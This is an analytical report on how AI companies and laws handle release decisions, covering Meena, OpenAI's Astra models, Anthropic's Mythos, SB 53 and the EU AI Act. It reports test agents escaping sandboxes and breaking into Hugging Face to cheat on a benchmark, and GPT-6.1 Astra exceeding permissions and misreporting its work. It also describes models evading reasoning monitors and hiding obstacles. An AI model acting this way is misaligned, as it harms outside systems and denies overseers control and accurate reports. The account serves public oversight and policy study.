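A company can make the review harder to bypass by building it into its release software. The software would block a feature's public release unless the review group had approved it or someone had granted a written exemption. Each exemption would name the person who granted it and the rule they relied on, and the reviewers would receive a copy before the release.

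The reviewers would not have to investigate every exemption. If a company grants 1,000 a year, a reviewer who spends one minute on each would need about 17 hours a year. In the medicines case, a line reading "chatbot can now read photographs of prescriptions; exempt as a small update" would probably have been enough for the reviewer to object.

The product team could still write a vague description, and a chief executive could order staff to skip the check. The software also controls only the company's own releases. Microsoft had its own access to GPT-4 and its own search engine, so a check inside OpenAI would not have stopped the test in India. A company that shares an unreleased model must either have its partner run the same check or withhold the model until the joint review is finished.

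## Stopping or delaying a release

Warnings sometimes lead a company to cancel a release, postpone it or limit it to a few selected users. In June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw models that were already on sale.

### Google's Meena

Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, in January 2020. Meena scored 79% on Google's measure of how sensible and specific replies were, compared with 86% for people. Google did not open it to the public, even as a demonstration, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias.

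When ChatGPT became a success almost three years later, critics argued that Google had lost its lead because of this caution. The timing gives the claim some support, but Meena was a much weaker system than ChatGPT, and a bad launch in 2020 might have set Google back further. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it, after users got it to post racist abuse. Google may also have had a commercial motive for holding Meena back, because a chatbot that answers questions directly competes with the search pages on which Google sells advertising. Google is still one of the leading AI developers in 2026, so the setback was not permanent.

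Google's leaders still acted as though they had been too careful, first by declaring a "code red" and then by releasing Bard. In 2020, they could have taken a middle course by releasing Meena in stages, starting with a few thousand invited users.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI slowed or stopped several projects in 2026 after failing to stop a test in time. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from agents running on an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

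Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a package service called Artifactory. In May, agents began using this service as a message board to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of what followed.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
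|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | An internal team noticed some of the activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory and searched the network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Took it offline, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests |
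| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Began stopping the tests, linked the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents searched for solutions online and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. Many already had the right answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking for days, which had no effect on their scores.

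The alarm on 27 June was the best chance to stop the test. The on-call staff had traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. In their defence, they were monitoring a hacking test, in which some hacking is normal. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own.

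OpenAI accepted that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It has also written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Those rules matter as much as the monitoring, because an alarm went off in June and the people who answered it let the test continue.

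### The training pause and the delay of GPT-6 Astra

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The company had voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

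OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came 27 days after the August announcement, but OpenAI had given no earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

The pause was also partial. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls, while OpenAI said a "significant number" of other projects had to wait. The April 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the new controls were those safeguards, or that it had not yet confirmed the rating. A critic could reply that OpenAI was deciding what counted as adequate while the work continued.

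Even so, OpenAI said the changes had caused great cost and delay to its research, which it accepted while competitors carried on. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" and called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. His objection applies to the whole industry more than to OpenAI, since no company can pause on behalf of its competitors.

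### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had planned to release the model in October and might have announced it on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference.

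Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved by being less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026), it "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects: staying within the scope of its task and its permissions, and telling users accurately what work it had done. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend.

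*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, as reporting that the model would proceed without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

GPT-6.1 Astra's two failings, exceeding its permissions and not reporting that it had done so, made each other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder that contains a locked file. The agent finds a colleague's password, unlocks the file, and reports only that the folder is tidy. The user then has no reason to change the password or check the file.

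The failings also undermined the argument OpenAI had used to release GPT-6 Astra. That model could break into well-protected systems, and OpenAI relied mainly on the model's training to keep it from doing so unprompted. OpenAI could not have made the same argument for GPT-6.1 Astra if the new model was at least as good at hacking and worse at respecting limits.

In statements quoted by news outlets, OpenAI gave no test scores or pass mark, and did not say who had made the decision or whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended it. If a company cancels a model, it may never publish a system card, and outsiders then know least about the models that worried reviewers most. OpenAI had suitable tests to report. Nine days after the cancellation, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for two updated smaller models, with separate pages on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings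 and avoiding deception.

Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield described the cancellation as a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

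Every model on sale, including GPT-6 Astra, sometimes goes beyond its instructions, so reviewers have to decide how often is too often. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell it. The comparison makes the decision look easier than it was. Baronchelli also noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

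### What GPT-6.2 Astra suggests about the bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra than they would have if GPT-6.1 had come out in October as planned. They could still use a smaller model from the 6.1 generation. The prices in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) show that OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol.

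GPT-6.2 Astra had a more serious capability rating than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated it High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The model's greater capability did not prevent its release, because OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards in such cases rather than cancellation.

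Seven weeks after cancelling a model partly because of how it reported its work, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a form of truthful reporting. In two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

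The release has good explanations other than a lower standard. The decline may have been smaller this time, and a model that stays within its permissions has less to hide. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions, though developers building other products on the model would need to write similar ones. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these explanations are enough without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores. The release shows that OpenAI has no rule against releasing a model that does worse on a particular honesty test. It appears to weigh the results together and consider what it can fix in the product.

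The good results also deserve some caution. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also limit a release to a small group. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, which it offered to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. On 2 June 2026, it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

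A week later, Anthropic released two successors. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, was for wider use. Limited access had given the company time to build those safeguards while some defenders benefited. But Anthropic also decided whose software got checked first, and a hospital or small business outside the programme had to wait.

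Vetting users doesn't prevent harm that a model causes by itself. In an April test described by KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, then went further and built a route to the wider internet. The UK AI Security Institute later recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Such behaviour could harm even a trustworthy partner, so approved users also need monitoring.

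### The government as a decider

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to order the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. It restored access on 1 July.

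Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a possible jailbreak of Fable 5. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order removed a product without making anyone much safer. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, and the government's evidence is not public.

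OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). No public order required this. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Lawfare argued that this was a licensing system in practice, since a company would find a request hard to refuse just after a competitor had lost two models.

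Government involvement has an advantage over a company's own review because officials have no launch date to meet and can act when an executive will not. In June, however, their legal tool was a rule about foreign nationals, which applied to dangerous and ordinary uses of Fable 5 alike. Informal requests are more flexible, but they make it hard to tell who is responsible, because OpenAI can attribute a limited release to the government while the government can call it voluntary.

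### Why these warnings prevailed

A measured decline, a recent incident and a substitute all counted against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Few of the warnings that executives set aside involved all three.

A company's reviewers could show that the new model did worse than the old one on tests the company already used. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old model exceeds its permissions in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one in 40. If the two models had the same failure rate, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. At the rates seen in the test, the new model would exceed its permissions about 20,000 more times a day if it handled a million tasks daily. An executive could not easily dismiss this result the way OpenAI's leaders dismissed testers who felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the old model was safe enough,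 and a series of small declines, each within the margin of error, could go unnoticed.

The Hugging Face incident, in which agents ignored the limits of their task, had happened only two months earlier. Executives who had just apologised for that behaviour had strong reasons not to sell a product that behaved the same way. This influence may not last, because a company that needs a recent accident to take a warning seriously will become less careful the longer it goes without one.

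OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI said other models that met its standard were coming soon. GPT-6 Astra itself was a harder case because it was a much larger advance, but customers still had GPT-5.6 Sol while they waited. Google had no public chatbot to offer instead of Meena, and its leaders later regarded the delay as a mistake.

These cases don't show what a company would do if its reviewers objected to a model that had no substitute while a competitor was ahead. They also don't reliably show how often warnings succeed, because a company can cancel a model without disclosing that it existed.

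### Use inside the company

Cancelling a release keeps a model from customers, but staff may continue to use it. In its public statements on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI did not say whether staff would do so. Jain said that development inside the company should also be safe, but that OpenAI applied an "extremely high bar" to releasing a model to users.

Companies have reasons to accept a lower bar for internal use, because their staff are far fewer than their customers, staff know the model's faults, and security teams can monitor them. But a model inside the company may also have access to its code, its research computers and other models, and it can harm people outside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran with fewer protections than a ChatGPT customer would have had. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack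 surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

OpenAI has since narrowed this gap. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, the company said it had introduced an alignment check that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The check is much like the review before a public release, though customers and outside testers see less of it.

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors.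 Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

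The sources were anonymous, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical of the staff. But their account of the models' abilities is credible, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Keeping such models internal would protect the public from misuse by outsiders, and companies could still sell products based on the models' work in fields such as science and mathematics. But it would give a few companies sole use of the most capable systems, and customers and independent researchers couldn't discover the systems' faults. It would also do little to address the concerns of employees who think the companies can't control the models at all. For them, the important decision comes before training or the first internal use, which is earlier than any decision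 about release.

A company that cancels a release could at least announce what will happen to the model, including whether staff will keep using it, what systems it can reach, and who has the authority to switch it off.

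## What the law requires and whether it covers trials

California already requires something close to such an announcement, though only in confidence. Under a law called SB 53, the largest AI developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. If staff keep using a cancelled model and assess that risk, the state should receive a summary.

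Most AI laws focus on release. A company needs to know whether it must assess a system before releasing it, whether the assessment or the rules behind it bind the company, and whether a trial counts as a release.

| | Must an assessment exist before release? | What binds the company? | Does a trial count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Its own published framework | Yes, unless outsiders get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
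| **EU, AI Act** | Yes, for the most powerful models now and for high-risk products later | Duties set by law | Usually, if the public can use the system |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Much as in California, from January 2027 | Its own published framework | Much as in California |
| **China, 2023 measures** | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | The regulator's requirements | Yes, if the service is open to the public |

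### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The company chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

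The company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. That reason would not exempt a model above the computing threshold, because the act does not let companies decide which models count as frontier models.

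However, the act sets no maximum level of risk, and no official has to approve a release. A company could report a serious danger and release the model the same day, if its framework allowed this. The act also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The company can also change its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish both four weeks later. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, whereas they might never have learned of one when Google considered lowering its internal standard for fairness.

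Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The smallest company subject to the full set of duties earns more than that in a day ($500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.4 million). Delaying an important model by a week could easily cost more than the fine. The penalty may still matter because a public finding that a company broke its safety promises would worry customers and investors.

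The law does not require anyone outside the company to check its compliance regularly. An earlier draft of the bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but legislators removed that requirement.

### Reviewers who report a danger

SB 53 partly compensates for this by protecting the people most likely to know about a violation. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that includes many reviewers. The company may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate that the company has broken the act. The same protection applies to reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

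The largest companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

These rules help more when a team bypasses a review than when an executive overrules it. A reviewer who learns that a team skipped a test required by the framework can report a violation. If the chief executive rejects her advice, she may have no violation to report, because the framework probably allows this. She would then have to show a catastrophic danger. The two Google reviewers who advised against releasing Bard could hardly have met that standard, though other California laws protect employees who report illegal conduct.

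### Whether a trial counts in California

The act's word for releasing a model is "deploy". Under its definition, a company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The exception clearly covers evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Without it, a company would have to publish its transparency report before those evaluators had produced the results that belong in it.

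A customer preview is harder to classify. Suppose a company gives 5,000 customers a new model for a month, calls this an evaluation and collects their comments, while the customers use the model to write software they will sell. The company could argue that its main purpose was to evaluate the model, and the attorney general could reply that the customers were simply using it. The act does not specify whose purpose counts.

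The attorney general's reading is more convincing. Companies learn from almost every release, so if collecting feedback were enough to make a release an evaluation, they could avoid the report for any release. On this reading, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it let selected organisations use the model on their own software, even though there were few users and the release was called a preview.

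Even a genuine evaluation is exempt only from the duties tied to deployment. The framework must still cover risks from internal use, and the bans on misleading statements and retaliation still apply.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not clearly fit any of the definition's four parts.

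| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No reported harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable, but the agents were taking a hacking test |

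KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The attorney general might contest this, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, while the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would also have to prove that the model deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk increased. Politico also concluded that the incident fell outside the rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

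A company must report a loss of control that injures one person, but may not have to report one in which agents break into another company and injure nobody. Yet the break-in could be a much better warning of a future catastrophe. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are also exempt from California's public records law, so the public might not have learned the details even if OpenAI had filed a report.

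In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a warning from Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Legislators could largely avoid that by applying the monitoring requirement only to companies above the existing $500 million threshold.

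### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the act took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own *Preparedness Framework* by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level against misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage.

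OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in the system card. Its tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had reached the same conclusion.

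OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that soon needs human help has fewer chances to carry out a harmful plan. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones to conclude that the model fell short of the relevant level. The same card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the hacking exercises, which is a reason for the same caution, though it does not prove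 that the model had reached that level.

If the framework already implied the condition about autonomy, OpenAI was interpreting it and may have complied with the law. If the condition was new, OpenAI was changing the framework and needed to amend it and publish a justification, for which a sentence in a system card would be a poor substitute. The duty to follow its framework would be nearly meaningless if a company could settle every ambiguity in its own favour on release day.

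The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex had become public by early December 2026, so the allegation remains unproven.

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, which relies less on disputed wording. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document for meeting its legal duties, each new model gets a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

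OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It can cite the ratings it published under the *Preparedness Framework* and extensive tests of Astra, including tests of whether the model attacks systems without permission. This evidence is a good response to the charge that OpenAI ignored the danger, but it is weaker against the charge that the company skipped a step it had promised. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally, in which case the dispute is about whether its public summaries were complete.

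Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, noted that companies choose the rules they must follow. This gives them an incentive to choose vague ones, because it is almost impossible to break a promise to "consider relevant risks", whereas outsiders can easily check whether a company has assigned a tier in four categories. California could weaken this incentive by requiring every framework to include some specific commitments, such as a pass mark for each important safeguard.

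### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies less on promises companies write themselves. Most of its duties begin when a company places a system or model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. This applies whether or not users pay, so a free public beta can count.

The act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules if the system is high-risk. Under the 2024 text of the act, a company that wants to test applicant-ranking software on real job applicants, for example, must send the authorities a plan and get their approval, which in most cases it can assume if they don't reply within 30 days. It generally needs the applicants' informed consent, must be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions, and must finish within six months, with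 one possible extension of six more. If the company meets all the conditions, the test does not count as placing the system on the market.

The EU therefore treats a real-world trial as something between research and a release, and requires protections designed for trials. This is better than forcing the company to choose between full compliance and none. But the scheme was written for systems with a specific purpose, such as ranking applicants, and fits a general chatbot badly. A company that opens a chatbot to the European public and calls it an experiment cannot rely on the research exception.

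Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, which it can learn well before a release.

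A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory prepares a model report before placing a model on the market and submits the report to the Commission's AI Office. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, which conditions would undermine that reasoning, and how the company decided to go ahead. In some cases the company can submit a short interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later.

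The model report goes further than California's transparency report because officials can read the company's reasons for accepting the risk. But the company does not need them to approve the report before it releases the model. An executive could still overrule her reviewers, though it would be harder to do so without giving a reason.

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the act's other duties. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the hiring software, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain other regulated products begin in August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began the same day, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*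 (Mills, 2026). The office can fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. The duty to assess risks for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the delay did not change it.

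### New York and China

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Both laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and neither covers access given for developing or evaluating a model. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

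The original ban would have given reviewers a much stronger argument, because an executive who released a model they rated unacceptable might have broken the law. It would also have required courts to decide what risk was unreasonable for a technology with almost no record of past catastrophes. The amended act avoids that problem, but it leaves the decision to the company.

China gives its regulator more control. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, public chatbots need the regulator's approval. Under guidance issued in 2024, companies were to test a model with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger set, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. American companies rarely publish a pass mark this clear.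 But many of the questions concern political content the government forbids, so a high score may reflect censorship more than safety.

The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a public trial, whatever it is called, but not a test by a company's own staff. It is less clear whether they cover trials with invited users. Baidu let invited users try its chatbot Ernie Bot from March 2023, before the measures existed, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had approval.

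### The White House Accord

The US has no comparable federal law. Its nearest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

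On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know what standards to apply.

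Although California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53, companies could still hire outside auditors. An auditor who compared a sample of release decisions with the reviewers' original drafts could discover deleted advice or skipped tests. But hiring an auditor does not by itself oblige a company to assess every model before release, and breaking a voluntary promise is not automatically illegal. Whether a trial counts as a release also matters less when the law imposes no duty on releases.

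A voluntary promise can become legally binding in other ways. If a company falsely advertises that it follows the accord, a state could accuse it of deceiving consumers. Companies can also make binding promises to officials. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. One requires the new company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). A director who approved a risky release to beat a competitor would have to explain how that served the mission.

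### A lawsuit about tests

General laws on deception, negligence and public nuisance apply to AI companies however "release" is defined. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, most of them in tests. Bonta described the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

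The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would cost a defendant $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

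OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other companies having the same problem is a reason to regulate them too, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The court has not yet ruled.

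Officials sometimes fail to distinguish a test from a release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July, but OpenAI was running an internal test. The difference determines which duties apply under SB 53. It matters much less under negligence or nuisance law, because a test that harms an outsider can also be careless.

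### Internal warnings as evidence

Most other lawsuits against OpenAI concern a product that people were already using. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults allegedly harmed by chatbots. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT caused his death.

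Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026. The state accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. It also alleges that OpenAI disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

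These are allegations, and the plaintiffs in the GPT-4o cases will need to establish what OpenAI's staff warned about and when. According to press accounts, employees complained that they had too little time for review before the May 2024 release, and testers expressed unease about the model's tone almost a year later. The complaints about time are evidence of a rushed review, but they do not prove that anyone had told OpenAI's leaders the model was dangerously sycophantic.

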